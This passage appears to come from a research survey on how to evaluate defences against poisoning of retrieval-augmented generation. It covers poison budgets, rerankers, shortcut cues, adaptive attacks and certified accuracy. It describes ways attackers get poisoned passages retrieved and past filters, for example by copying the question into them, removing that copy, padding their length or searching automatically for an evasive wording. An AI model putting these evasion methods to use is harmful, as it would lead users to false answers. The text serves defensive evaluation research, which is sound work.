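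Evaluators can study redundancy less artificially by counting, for each question, how many of the k passages retrieved from the clean corpus support the right answer. They can then report results separately for questions with zero, one, two, and at least three such passages. This requires only the retrieved sets already in the matched record and a judgement of whether each passage supports the right answer.

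Corpus size matters for a similar reason. PoisonedRAG's 500 poisoned passages for Natural Questions made up about 0.02% of a corpus of 2.7 million texts. To run many defences on one laptop, Kumar and Sahaym used corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, of which 1.5% to 2.3% were poisoned. Poisoned passages reach the top k more easily when they compete with fewer genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym note that one of their edited sets of passages, 93% of which were still retrieved in the small corpus, would be retrieved less often among millions of documents.

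### One poisoned passage in five, or five in five

The poison budget p is hard to interpret without the retrieval depth k. If there are five poisoned passages, at least five of the retrieved passages are genuine at k = 10, but possibly none are at k = 5.

When one of the five passages is poisoned, the system still has genuine evidence and must weigh it against a single passage that contradicts it. Defences that count votes or look for agreement are designed for this case. When all five are poisoned, the context holds no genuine evidence, so the model can answer correctly only from what it learned in training. The other safe outcome is to abstain.

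Dahal and Xiong tested both budgets with k = 5. The table gives the percentage of answers under attack that a language model judged to endorse the target, meaning that they asserted it as true. The rates are lower than the string-matching counts for the same runs, largely because string matching also counts answers that mention the target only to reject it.

| Dataset | Defence | p = 1 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
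| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 11 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | KeywordAgg | 38 | 71 |
| HotpotQA | Warning prompt | 66 | 93 |
| Natural Questions | TrustRAG | 9 | 3 |
| Natural Questions | KeywordAgg | 23 | 57 |
| Natural Questions | Warning prompt | 64 | 91 |

Each comparison with TrustRAG covers only the questions, between 65 and 80 out of 100, on which the judge reached a verdict for both systems. The TrustRAG figures come from its comparison with KeywordAgg.

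TrustRAG's lead over KeywordAgg on HotpotQA is 27 points with one poisoned passage and 61 with five. KeywordAgg is likely to fail with five because most or all of the separate answers it counts come from poisoned passages, while TrustRAG does slightly better with five than with one. Testing only at p = 5 would therefore exaggerate TrustRAG's advantage over KeywordAgg for anyone worried about a single planted page. The number of poisoned passages can affect detectors even more strongly, and one that Dahal and Xiong tested went from intercepting nearly every target answer to intercepting none.

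The poison budget is also only an upper limit on how many poisoned passages the model reads. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released filter on PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions, with p = 5 and k = 5. The attack's code adds a copy of the question to each passage. With this copy included, an average of 4.79 poisoned passages reached the top five, and all five did so for 86 of 100 questions. When the researchers removed it, the average fell to 2.40 and all five were retrieved for only 14 questions, although the budget and depth were unchanged. Evaluators should therefore report the number of poisoned passages that reached the model as well as p and k, preferably as a distribution over questions.

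In the first of these tests, the filter removed 99% of the retrieved poison but left 84 of the 100 questions with no context, so any answers to those would have come from the model's memory. A test in which poison can fill all five retrieved passages can't show whether a filter can tell good passages from bad ones, because most questions have no good passages to keep.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that a budget of one poisoned passage is the more realistic test. Planting enough text to outnumber the correct passages takes the attacker more effort and is easier to notice. PoisonedRAG can work without a majority, though, contrary to their claim that it needs one. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, one of its passages in a context of five was enough for the undefended system to endorse the target on 42% of Natural Questions queries and 35% of HotpotQA queries. The other four passages don't necessarily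 contradict the poisoned one. If most Natural Questions queries have fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, often only one or two will give the right answer.

A comparison should include a budget of one poisoned passage (p = 1) and at least one budget large enough for poisoned passages to make up a majority of the k passages retrieved. Every defence should be tested at the k that the real system uses, because changing k between defences would give some of them more genuine evidence than others.

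### Document splitting and reranking

Many working systems split documents into short chunks before indexing them and use a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate passage together with the question, reorders the candidates and keeps only the best. Most evaluations omit both steps. For example, an evaluator may plant ready-made passages in an index and send the retriever's top five straight to the answering model.

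Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, report that many existing attacks become much weaker once these steps are in place. They measure how much of a planted document's match with the question survives splitting:

signal retention = (highest score of any chunk) / (score of the whole document).

For PoisonedRAG, median retention on 100 Natural Questions documents was 0.32 at a chunk size of 128, the smallest tested, and about 0.39 higher at 512. The researchers found that rerankers reliably kept a chunk only when retention was at least 0.70, and every PoisonedRAG document fell below that level at the smallest size. How far this applies to other evaluations depends on the length of the poisoned text. PoisonedRAG's released passages for Natural Questions, as the attack's code inserts them, have a median length of 36 words, and most systems would keep a text that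 short in one piece. Splitting should matter more when the attacker hides a false claim in a long document.

Results for rerankers are similar. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds that reranking can strongly reduce the success of earlier attacks, but that a newer attack remains dangerous even with a single planted document. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which covers another recent attack, adding a reranker lowered the share of attacked questions with a poisoned passage in the top ten results from 84.6% to 73.2%, and larger rerankers lowered it to about 68%. The first reranker also reduced the attack success rate by 10.7 percentage points. When the researchers combined reranking with a retriever that also matches words, 41.5% of the attacks still succeeded.

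All three papers introduce a new attack, so their writers had a reason to show older ones failing. The finding is still plausible, and it affects how an evaluator should set up the baseline. If the deployed system has a reranker, all four conditions should include it. Comparing a retriever alone with a defended system that includes a reranker credits the defence with protection that the reranker provides. Adding a reranker and testing only an old attack is also a mistake, because the undefended ASR may be so low that every defence looks unnecessary, even though a current attack would still succeed.

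A benchmark that uses a reranker should also report two depths, the number of candidates the reranker receives and the number it passes on. The second should be compared with p, since it determines how many passages the answering model reads.

### Poison that gives itself away

A filter is supposed to detect poison by some property that an attacker can't easily avoid. If the poison in a test also differs from clean text in a trivial way, a filter can score well by detecting that difference instead. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. Kumar and Sahaym looked for shortcuts in the 21 evaluations they surveyed, using released code and data where available.

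| Poison in the evaluation | Number of evaluations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the attacked question word for word | 8 | TrustRAG, RSB |
| Has an unusual length or repeated text instead | 5 | RobustRAG, AV Filter |
| Has neither | 2 | the layered RAGuard of Pushkal Kumar and colleagues |
| Could not be determined | 6 | the RAGuard of Cheng and colleagues |

The practice of including the question verbatim comes from PoisonedRAG, whose code adds it to every poisoned passage so that the retriever will rank the passage highly. The passages that Zou and colleagues released don't include the question, so two evaluators can both say they used PoisonedRAG's released passages but have run different tests, depending on whether they added the question. According to TrustRAG's paper, the question was removed from its poisoned passages, but Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's released code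 adds it.

In four of the five evaluations in the second row, the researchers built the poison by repeating a piece of text two to ten times. The fifth tested D-SCAN, a detector that looks for unusual patterns of attention, on clean passages that were all 100 words long and poisoned ones that had 119 to 162 words. Counting words separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. D-SCAN may well detect something more meaningful than length, but a high score on this data can't show that it does.

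To test how much filters rely on the copy of the question in each poisoned passage, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The table shows the percentage of passages each filter missed. The first row is a baseline, a plain search for the question's exact wording.

| Filter | Clean passages flagged, question present | Poison missed, question present | Poison missed, question deleted |
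|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the question | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.2 |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 6.5 | 19.1 | 76.3 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| RAGDefender | 2.5 | 4.5 | 17.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When the question was present, the exact search missed less poison than RAGuard and flagged fewer clean passages. After the question was deleted, RAGuard missed three quarters of the poison, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender, another filter that looks for clusters of similar passages, performed much better. But they can use a different cue, because PoisonedRAG plants five passages that resemble one another. Deleting the question doesn't remove that resemblance; only a test with p = 1 would.

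In a medical corpus, the poisoned passages were far shorter than the clean ones, and flagging short passages caught all of the poison with no false alarms. Kumar and Sahaym then padded the poison to normal length with shuffled words from clean sentences, which add no meaning. TrustRAG's first stage had missed none of the poison before the padding, but missed 83% of it afterwards.

The researchers padded the poisoned passages with shuffled words to test the effect of length separately from that of fluency. RAGuard partly measures how predictable the wording is, so padding with ordinary prose makes a passage look more natural as well as longer. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 0 to 52% when the padding was normal clean sentences but stayed at 0 with shuffled words, so length had little to do with the rise. An earlier draft of the paper gave prominence to a similar result for the perplexity filter,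 but the researchers withdrew the claim after running the shuffled version.

The cue that matters also varies by corpus. For a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves, deleting the question raised the miss rate by 42 points on financial documents and by only 1 on medical ones. Matching the length raised it by 98 points on medical documents and by 1 on financial ones. An evaluator who tried only one of these changes could easily conclude that a filter relied on the passages' content when it was using the other cue.

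Each result rests on only 40 questions, and most of the filters are the researchers' own versions. Outside Natural Questions, they generated the poison from templates, which probably makes it easier to spot than text a real attacker would write. Their two measures (how often the question appears verbatim and how much the lengths overlap) predicted which corpora would give inflated results, but predicted the wrong direction for 40 of the 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence.

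Shortcuts can also distort a comparison between different kinds of defence. A filter can detect poisoned passages by their unusual length, which RobustRAG never checks. A filter that beats RobustRAG on such passages may therefore lose its lead against an attacker who writes passages of ordinary length.

### A check that takes a few minutes

Anyone with the retrieved passages can test for these shortcuts without running a defence or a language model. For each retrieved passage, record whether it is poisoned, how many words it has, and what share of the question's words it contains. Then treat each of the two numbers as if it were a detector's suspicion score and calculate

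AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one poisoned and one clean passage in which the poisoned passage scores higher, counting each tied pair as half.

Suppose two poisoned passages have 35 and 90 words, and four clean ones have 60, 80, 100 and 120. Shorter passages count as more suspicious. The 35-word passage is shorter than all four clean ones and the 90-word passage is shorter than two, so the poison scores higher in 6 of 8 pairs and the AUROC is 0.75. A value near 0 is as much of a warning as one near 1, because it means the poison is generally longer than the clean text and a detector could flag long passages instead. In Kumar and Sahaym's financial corpus, the AUROC for shortness was 0.098.

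The clean passages in this calculation should be ones retrieved for the same questions. Random passages from the corpus share few words with the questions, so poisoned passages would stand out from them even if they looked no different from the genuine passages the filter receives.

If one of these simple scores does about as well as the defence, the test provides no evidence that the defence detects anything else. The next step is to remove the cue and run the test again. The edited passages must still be retrieved and must still state the target answer, because an edit that makes poison harder to detect can also make it harmless. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both cues from the medical poison, their filter missed all of the retrieved poison, but only 18% of the planted passages still reached the candidate set.

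## Testing against informed attackers and reading certificates

Kumar and Sahaym edited existing poison to find out which cue each filter used. An attacker who knew which filter was running could make the same edits to get past it. This would be a simple adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Most published results come from attacks that are older than the defence and so weren't designed to beat it.

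For a fixed set of questions, the worst-case accuracy of a defended system is the lowest accuracy that any attack within stated limits could cause. A test with one attack tries only one of the possibilities, so

worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the tested attack.

For example, TrustRAG's 74% accuracy on HotpotQA under PoisonedRAG means its worst-case accuracy on those questions is 74% or lower. Similarly, the measured ASR of 13% is a lower bound on the worst-case ASR, because the best attack would succeed at least that often. An adaptive test also gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but usually a tighter one.

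Evaluators who have already run several attacks can tighten the bound without further runs by counting a question as correct only if the system answered it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each leave 80 of 100 questions correct and no question fails under both, the average accuracy is 80%, but an attacker who chose the better attack for each question would leave only 60 correct.

A defence against retrieval poisoning should not be called robust until someone who knows how it works has tried to break it. In older branches of machine-learning security, many defences failed this kind of test. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two researchers broke ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs by targeting the statistic each one used. Later teams broke most of the defences accepted at a single conference, and then thirteen more.

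An adaptive test is hard to interpret unless it specifies what the attacker knows, how many passages and queries and how much computing time the attacker may use, and how much the adapted attack harms the undefended system.

### What the attacker knows

TriShieldRAG has three layers. The first screens documents as they enter the collection, the second reorders the retrieved passages by how trustworthy they appear, and the third compares the answers of three language models from different vendors. In a test on 100 questions, using PoisonedRAG's released passages and the full Natural Questions corpus, the defence lowered the ASR from 79% to 1%.

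Mohanty and colleagues then gave the attacker one piece of knowledge, that the first layer relied on finding the question copied word for word. They removed the copied question and reformatted the documents, but kept the false text. The first layer's suspicion score fell from 0.500 to 0.000, and it let through all 500 documents tested across three corpora. The other two layers did not make up for this. The ASR was 62% with the defence and 56% without it on Natural Questions, and 85% with it and 86% without it on HotpotQA.

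This attacker ran no search, sent no queries to any model and had no access to the retriever. These limits make the attack's success more convincing, because anyone who had read the defence's specification could do the same. The test is therefore strong evidence that TriShieldRAG is not robust. It is much weaker evidence of how bad the worst case is, because a more capable attacker could do more damage, as the researchers point out.

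The same limits weaken the evidence from a failed attack. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, report that their detector, RAGuard, withstands two adaptive attacks they designed for it. RAGuard retrieves three times as many passages as the system needs and removes those that look suspicious. It looks for passages whose two halves differ greatly in how predictable their wording is, that have at least one very unpredictable half, or that match the question unusually closely. To evade RAGuard, an attacker would have to avoid all three signs and still get the passage retrieved. Paraphrasing the poison or rewriting it by hand would be a weak test, since either could make the wording more predictable without much changing how closely it matches the question.

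There is also independent evidence against the claim. Kumar and Sahaym's version of RAGuard missed most of the poison after they deleted the copied question. They had not tailored that edit to RAGuard, so an attack designed to evade it would probably do at least as well.

### What the attacker may spend

Choudhary and colleagues tested the AV Filter against a much better-informed attacker, who knows the question, the model and all the genuine passages retrieved with the poisoned one. An automated search looks for a passage that still leads to the target answer but attracts less of the unusual attention that the filter detects. The attacker can poison one of the ten passages, and the search took up to 18,617 seconds per question (just over five hours) on one high-end graphics processor.

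The researchers tried two search methods on two models and three datasets. Across these twelve combinations, the ASR with the filter on ranged from 10% to 35% and averaged 22.08%. Ordinary PoisonedRAG passages averaged 7.3% against the filter on the same models and datasets. The adapted attack therefore appears to succeed about three times as often, but it was tested on 20 questions per dataset rather than 100, and the selection favoured questions on which earlier attacks had already worked.

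Choosing vulnerable questions is reasonable when each one takes hours, but it makes the result hard to compare with others. The paper describes the adapted attack's success rates as lower than those of the undefended system. But with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the ordinary attack had an ASR of only 9.2% without a defence in the main experiments, while the adapted attack reached 25% and 35% with the filter on. The 20 selected questions were probably easier to attack, so this doesn't prove that the filter made matters worse. Settling this would require running the undefended system on the same 20 questions with the same adapted passages, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

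The sample is also small. An ASR of 35% is 7 successes in 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 57%. The researchers ran the adaptive test once per setting, compared with five times for their other experiments. They also ended each search early if the passage's attention fell below the filter's threshold, without checking whether the passage still produced the target answer. Searching until the passage met both conditions might have succeeded more often.

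The ASR also leaves out most of the wrong answers. Accuracy averaged only 35% over the twelve combinations, and about 43% of the answers were neither correct nor the attacker's. With Llama 2 on Natural Questions, accuracy was only 15% under one version of the attack, although the ASR of 10% would suggest that the filter worked. The selected questions may have been difficult to begin with, and without their clean accuracy nobody can tell how many of the errors the attack caused.

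Choudhary and colleagues regard the attack as an extreme case because of the time and access it needs. The access is the better argument, since few outsiders know exactly which passages a system will retrieve. The time is less reassuring, because someone who wants to change the answer to one important question may well be willing to spend five hours on it. The test is demanding because of how much it lets the attacker know. It shows that the filter can be evaded, but its sample is too small to estimate how often.

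Evaluators should also state where in the ranking the poison may appear, because some defences trust highly ranked passages more. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) present such a defence for web search in *ReliabilityRAG*, reasoning that attackers find it hard to reach the top result. For large retrieved sets, the system draws small samples of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and the model answers from each sample. A second model checks which answers contradict one another. The system then keeps the largest group of samples whose answers do not conflict and writes the final answer from those samples.

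When Mistral-7B answered RealtimeQA questions using 50 retrieved documents, the attack success rate of an ordinary planted instruction was roughly 22% if the attacker's document came first and 1% if it came last. An informed attacker would aim for the first position, so a result for position 50 describes an attacker who couldn't reach the top.

### Whether the adapted attack still does harm

Changing an attack to avoid detection can also make it less effective. In the TriShieldRAG test, the ASR of the undefended system fell from 79% to 56% when the attack changed. If the defended system had also scored 56%, comparing that with the original 79% would have made the defence appear to reduce ASR by 23 points, when the weaker attack accounted for the entire drop. The undefended system therefore needs to be tested separately against each attack.

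Shen and colleagues ran this control for ReliabilityRAG. Their adapted document pushes the model towards naming both the correct option and the false one, an answer the contradiction checker rarely flags. The table gives results for one poisoned document among 50, with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, averaged over five runs. Each cell shows the percentage for the ordinary attack, then for the adapted attack.

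| Position of the poison | Poison among the documents kept | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4 → 72.4 | 38.8 → 39.0 | 55.2 → 57.8 |
| 25 | 12.3 → 12.6 | 21.2 → 28.6 | 69.0 → 70.6 |
| 50 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 9.2 → 33.4 | 71.8 → 71.2 |

The paper concludes that the adapted attack gets past the filter more often but is less harmful, but these two results occur at different positions. The attack was clearly less harmful at positions 25 and 50, where it got past the filter no more often than the ordinary attack. At position 1 it got past the filter more often, and it harmed the undefended system as much as the ordinary attack did. Something else must explain why the defended system's accuracy held up at position 1, perhaps the model's tendency to prefer the plain correct answer when it also sees genuine documents that agree.

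The results for position 50 provide almost no evidence about the contradiction checker. With the sampling weights in the paper, the system would draw the last document at least once for only about 2% of questions, so changing its text could hardly affect the results.

This test reports the right things, including whether the attack evaded the component it targeted, but the attack is mild. It uses one idea, one model and one dataset. At position 1 the older, ordinary attack did more damage than this one, so the 55.2% measured under that attack is still the upper bound on ReliabilityRAG's accuracy. A stronger test would search for a document that passes the contradiction checker and does more damage.

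### Proving that an answer cannot change

A defence that withstands every attack tested may still fail against a better one. Proofs for individual questions, such as those for RobustRAG, can rule this out within stated limits. A question counts towards certified accuracy if the system provably answers it correctly no matter how an attacker rewrites up to m of the k retrieved passages.

The proof depends on the isolate-then-aggregate design that RobustRAG uses, and it has four steps.

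1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, with any randomness switched off.
2. An attacker who controls m passages can therefore change at most m of the k answers, because no answer draws on more than one passage.
3. The evaluator works out the most harmful change that m answers could make to the combined result.
4. If the final answer would still be correct, the question is certified for that m and k.

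A majority vote is a simplified example of how this works, since it counts whole answers while RobustRAG's keyword variant counts keywords. Ten passages each produce one answer to the question about the highest mountain. Seven answers are "Everest", two are "K2" and one is "I don't know". At worst, an attacker with m passages can move m votes from Everest to K2.

| Poisoned passages (m) | Fewest votes for Everest | Most votes for K2 | Everest certain to win? |
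|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | no |

If the winner has v1 votes on clean passages and the runner-up has v2, the result cannot change as long as

v1 − m > v2 + m, or v1 − v2 > 2m.

Here the lead is five votes, so the answer is certified for up to two poisoned passages. The certificate holds for every wrong answer. An attacker promoting "Mount Fuji" would need four passages to win, because Fuji starts with no votes, but the certificate has to allow for the easier attack in favour of K2.

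For the keyword variant, the evaluator must consider which keywords could reach the final prompt. According to Choudhary and colleagues' summary, the system keeps a keyword if the number of answers containing it exceeds m, the number of passages that might be poisoned. With m = 1, the system always keeps "Everest", which appears in at least six answers whatever the attacker does, and never keeps "Fuji", which can appear in one at most. "K2" appears in two genuine answers, and the attacker can lower that to one or raise it to three, so the attacker can determine whether the system keeps it. The evaluator therefore runs the last step twice, with "Everest" alone and with "Everest" and "K2" together, and certifies the question if the model answers correctly both times. In general, the system always keeps keywords that appear in more than 2m clean answers and never keeps those that appear in none,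 while the attacker may control the rest.

Such an argument doesn't work for an ordinary RAG system because the model reads all the passages together, so one poisoned passage could change the whole answer. Asking several models doesn't help if they all read the same passages. When poison filled the context in the TriShieldRAG experiments, the three models' agreement reached 0.96 while the ASR approached 99%. Mohanty and colleagues had reasoned that their second and third layers would work as long as poison made up less than half of the retrieved passages. The limits they measured in three settings were 21%, 25% and 56%. With one poisoned passage in five, below all three limits, 13% of the attacks still succeeded.

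### Reading a certified figure

On RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 38% for RobustRAG and none for the plain system, although the two have similar clean accuracies (71% and 69%). So for 38 of every 100 questions there is a proof that no attack within the stated limit can make RobustRAG's answer wrong. The other 33 correct answers have no proof. Some may survive every possible attack anyway, because the calculation assumes the most harmful combination of changes, even if no real text would produce it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound:

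certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under a tested attack.

Better proofs raise the figure on the left, and the one on the right falls as attacks improve. The missing certificate for the plain system means only that this method can't rule out any attack on it, and some attacks may still fail.

All three quantities must refer to the same questions, model, scoring rule, k and m. Choudhary and colleagues measured 55% accuracy for RobustRAG's keyword variant on RealtimeQA, using Mistral-7B and one PoisonedRAG passage in ten. They measured a clean accuracy of 56% for the same defence, while Xiang and colleagues measured 71%, so the two papers clearly differ in model, scoring or set-up. The figures of 38% and 55% therefore don't form a valid range for the worst case.

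Certified and measured accuracy are not directly comparable either. A filter with 60% accuracy under PoisonedRAG is not necessarily more robust than a defence with 38% certified accuracy, because a new attack could lower the 60% but not the 38%.

The certificate assumes that at most m poisoned passages reach the model, but it doesn't stop an attacker from planting more. If m is one and two poisoned passages are retrieved, the certificate no longer guarantees anything about the answer. Some answers will still be correct, and in the mountain example three poisoned passages win only if all three support K2. But accuracy can fall quickly, as it did for KeywordAgg when all five retrieved passages could be poisoned. Shen and colleagues found that when planted instructions filled four of ten passages, accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 26% for RobustRAG and about 52% for ReliabilityRAG. They had replaced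 passages that lacked the right answer with rewritten ones that contained it, so an ordinary corpus would probably give lower figures.

Adding another defence can also invalidate a certificate. Choudhary and colleagues placed the AV Filter in front of RobustRAG and measured an average ASR of 1.22%, lower than with either defence alone. But the filter processes all the passages together, so a poisoned passage could survive it and cause it to remove a genuine one. One passage could then affect more than one vote, so the original proof for m = 1 would no longer apply. The combination may well be safer in practice, but certifying it would require a new proof.

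### Guarantees about something else

ReliabilityRAG also has theorems about which documents the system keeps. The theorem for the simplest version, which compares an answer from each document, assumes that the contradiction checker makes no mistakes and that less than half of the documents are poisoned. Answers from genuine documents then never contradict one another and always contradict those from poisoned documents, so the largest group of documents without contradictions is exactly the genuine ones. The model could still misread those documents and answer incorrectly, so the theorem does not certify accuracy.

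A second theorem covers a checker that makes mistakes. If at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and the error rates are low enough, the probability of keeping any poison approaches zero as k grows. However, the permitted error rate between genuine answers shrinks as k grows. It must be below about 6% with eight genuine documents out of ten, and below about 1.3% with 40 out of 50. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent. An informed attacker has good reason to break this assumption, because an answer worded to avoid contradicting one genuine answer will probably avoid contradicting the others too.

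For the sampling version, Shen and colleagues consider a case in which poison holds 10% of the total sampling weight. They calculate that with 20 samples of two documents each, the system returns a robust answer with a probability of at least 97.86%, provided the step that combines the samples works perfectly. The top document in their experiments had almost exactly this weight, yet when it was poisoned, the system kept it for 61.4% of questions, even under the ordinary attack. The main reason is probably that only about a quarter of the documents retrieved for RealtimeQA contained the right answer word for word. The system drops material from which the model can't answer, which leaves the poison with a much larger share of the rest. A sample that pairs the poison with a genuine document may also yield the right answer, in which case keeping it does no harm. Either way, the 97.86% can't be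 relied on for ordinary search results.

The guarantee for RAGuard is weaker still. Cheng and colleagues assume that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of the k passages it reads are genuine. Let x be the share of poison in the corpus multiplied by the share of poison that gets past the filters. Their theorem then states that, for x below one half,

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−ck), where c = (1/3)(1/2 − x)²x.

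The right-hand side is largest when x is 1/6, which makes c equal to 1/162. With k = 5, the setting in the paper, the theorem therefore guarantees an accuracy of at most 3%. As the filters improve, x and the guarantee both approach zero, so a perfect filter would have a guaranteed accuracy of 0%. The 99.9% accuracy measured under PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions applies to one fixed attack, and the theorem guarantees practically nothing about other attacks.

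## Deciding whether an answer is correct, wrong or captured

Every rate reported so far, certified or measured, depends on a rule for deciding which answers are correct and which ones the attacker has captured. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found that they use "protection" for quite different measured outcomes. Papers on poisoning mostly use the same names, accuracy and ASR, but they score answers differently, and the choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two defences.

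### Six labels and the rules that assign them

An answer to an attacked question may be correct, endorse the target, give some other wrong answer, or abstain. Some answers are too unclear to classify. A correct answer, a wrong one or an abstention can also mention the target without endorsing it, so evaluators should record mentions separately. Dahal and Xiong use a language model to label endorsement, correctness and abstention separately, with "uncertain" as an option for each.

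The simplest scoring rules compare strings. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. Substring matching accepts any answer that contains the reference, and counts an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's target answer. *ProGRank* (2026), which presents a defence of that name, counts an attack as successful only if the correct answer is also absent. The table applies these rules to the question about the highest mountain, with Mount Fuji as the target.

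| Answer | Suitable label | Correct by exact match | Attack succeeds by substring match | Attack succeeds by the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest. | correct | yes | no | no |
| The highest mountain is Mount Everest. | correct | no | no | no |
| Mount Fuji. | target endorsed | no | yes | yes |
| Mount Fuji, not Mount Everest. | target endorsed | no | yes | no |
| One passage names Mount Fuji, but it is Mount Everest. | correct, target mentioned | no | yes | no |
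| One passage names Mount Fuji, but I can't confirm that. | abstained, target mentioned | no | yes | yes |
| Either Mount Everest or Mount Fuji. | uncertain | no | yes | no |
| K2. | other wrong answer | no | no | no |
| I don't know. | abstained | no | no | no |

Exact match marks "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" as wrong because of the extra words. The stricter rule for attack success counts an answer only if it names Mount Fuji, the attacker's target, and doesn't name Mount Everest. This correctly excludes answers that name Mount Everest and reject Mount Fuji, but it also excludes "Mount Fuji, not Mount Everest", where the attack clearly succeeded.

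ProGRank's accuracy rule also requires the attacker's target answer to be absent, so a system that answers "Mount Everest" and explains why Mount Fuji is wrong gets no credit. ProGRank uses other measures on clean data, and these differ by dataset, so readers can't subtract its accuracy under attack from its clean accuracy.

Other errors depend on the particular words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that substring matching will find the target "no" in "I do not know". *PURPOSE* (2026), an attack paper, describes a question whose target contains the correct answer, "midpiece". The stricter rule can never record a success on such a question, because every answer that gives the target also contains the correct answer.

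A language-model judge can avoid these errors, but its labels depend on its instructions. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge's prompt under which a hedged answer like "Some sources suggest Mount Fuji" counts as endorsement, but its guidelines for human annotators class such an answer as unclear if the system takes no position. PURPOSE has a separate label, "both", for answers that name both candidates, and counts it towards the ASR. ProGRank's judge has to choose between "attack", "correct" and "other".

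Human annotators make mistakes too. One who doesn't know that Sagarmatha is the Nepali name for Everest may mark "Sagarmatha" as wrong, while a judge with a good list of aliases would accept it.

Whether a mention is harmless depends on what the attacker wants. An attack meant to make people believe a false claim about a mountain has failed if the answer mentions the claim only to reject it. But if the attacker wants to put a product name or a link in front of readers, a mention may be enough, and substring matching would be the better rule.

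### The same answers scored twice

Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that substring matching had counted as preventions or introductions for TrustRAG on HotpotQA. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions, meaning that the undefended answer endorsed the target and the defended one did not, but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, TrustRAG's answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. The defence therefore had a net benefit of 10 answers on these 40 questions, whereas substring matching had shown none.

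This review covered only the questions on which the string label had changed. On another 40 questions, both answers contained the target, and TrustRAG may have changed an endorsement of the target to a rejection without changing the label. Dahal and Xiong also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each saved answer endorsed the target. The table gives the counts per 100 questions with one poisoned passage each.

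| Dataset | System | Contains the target | Endorses the target | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No defence | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA | KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 13 |
| HotpotQA | Warning prompt | 72 | 61 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| Natural Questions | KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 | 13 |
| Natural Questions | Warning prompt | 70 | 55 | 13 |
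| Natural Questions | TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | 11 |

TrustRAG has no effect on HotpotQA when measured by string matching, but it is the strongest of the three defences when measured by judged endorsement, lowering the count from 35 to 11. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG is slightly worse than KeywordAgg by string matching (46 against 42) but much better by endorsement (7 against 20). The warning prompt looks even more harmful under the judge, adding 26 endorsements on HotpotQA compared with 12 answers that contain the target.

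The number of answers that contain the target is the sum of two groups:

contains the target = endorses it in those words + mentions it without endorsing it.

A defence can shrink the first group while enlarging the second. TrustRAG's long explanations often repeat a claim in order to reject it. On HotpotQA, the gap between the two scores is 49 for TrustRAG, 25 for the undefended system and 11 for the warning prompt, though uncertain answers account for part of each gap. A defence that removed the poison and gave a two-word answer would have almost no gap, even if it protected users no better.

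Exact match penalises long answers even more, because a 170-word explanation can't equal a two-word reference. It also does badly on the shorter answers of an undefended system. On the 100 attacked HotpotQA questions, the undefended system's clean accuracy was 16% by exact match. On a separate set of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge marked at least 87 (44%) of the undefended system's answers correct.

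### When string matching and a judge agree

Dekel and colleagues also scored their results in both ways, and saw the same pattern each time. With Llama as the answering model and one poisoned passage among five, they measured these success rates (in per cent):

| Dataset | Scoring rule | ASR, ordinary attention | ASR, SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | String matching | 68 | 41 |
| HotpotQA | Judge | 73 | 46 |
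| Natural Questions | String matching | 41 | 17 |
| Natural Questions | Judge | 53 | 28 |

The judge gives higher rates, but SDAG reduces the ASR by almost the same amount under both rules. This doesn't contradict Dahal and Xiong's finding. Dekel and colleagues prompt the system for a short answer, which leaves little room to mention a claim and then reject it. Their judge, Phi-3-medium, also counts an attack as successful if the answer includes the target, whether or not the system endorses it. The two rules therefore measure nearly the same thing. The judge's higher rates probably come from answers that give the target in different words.

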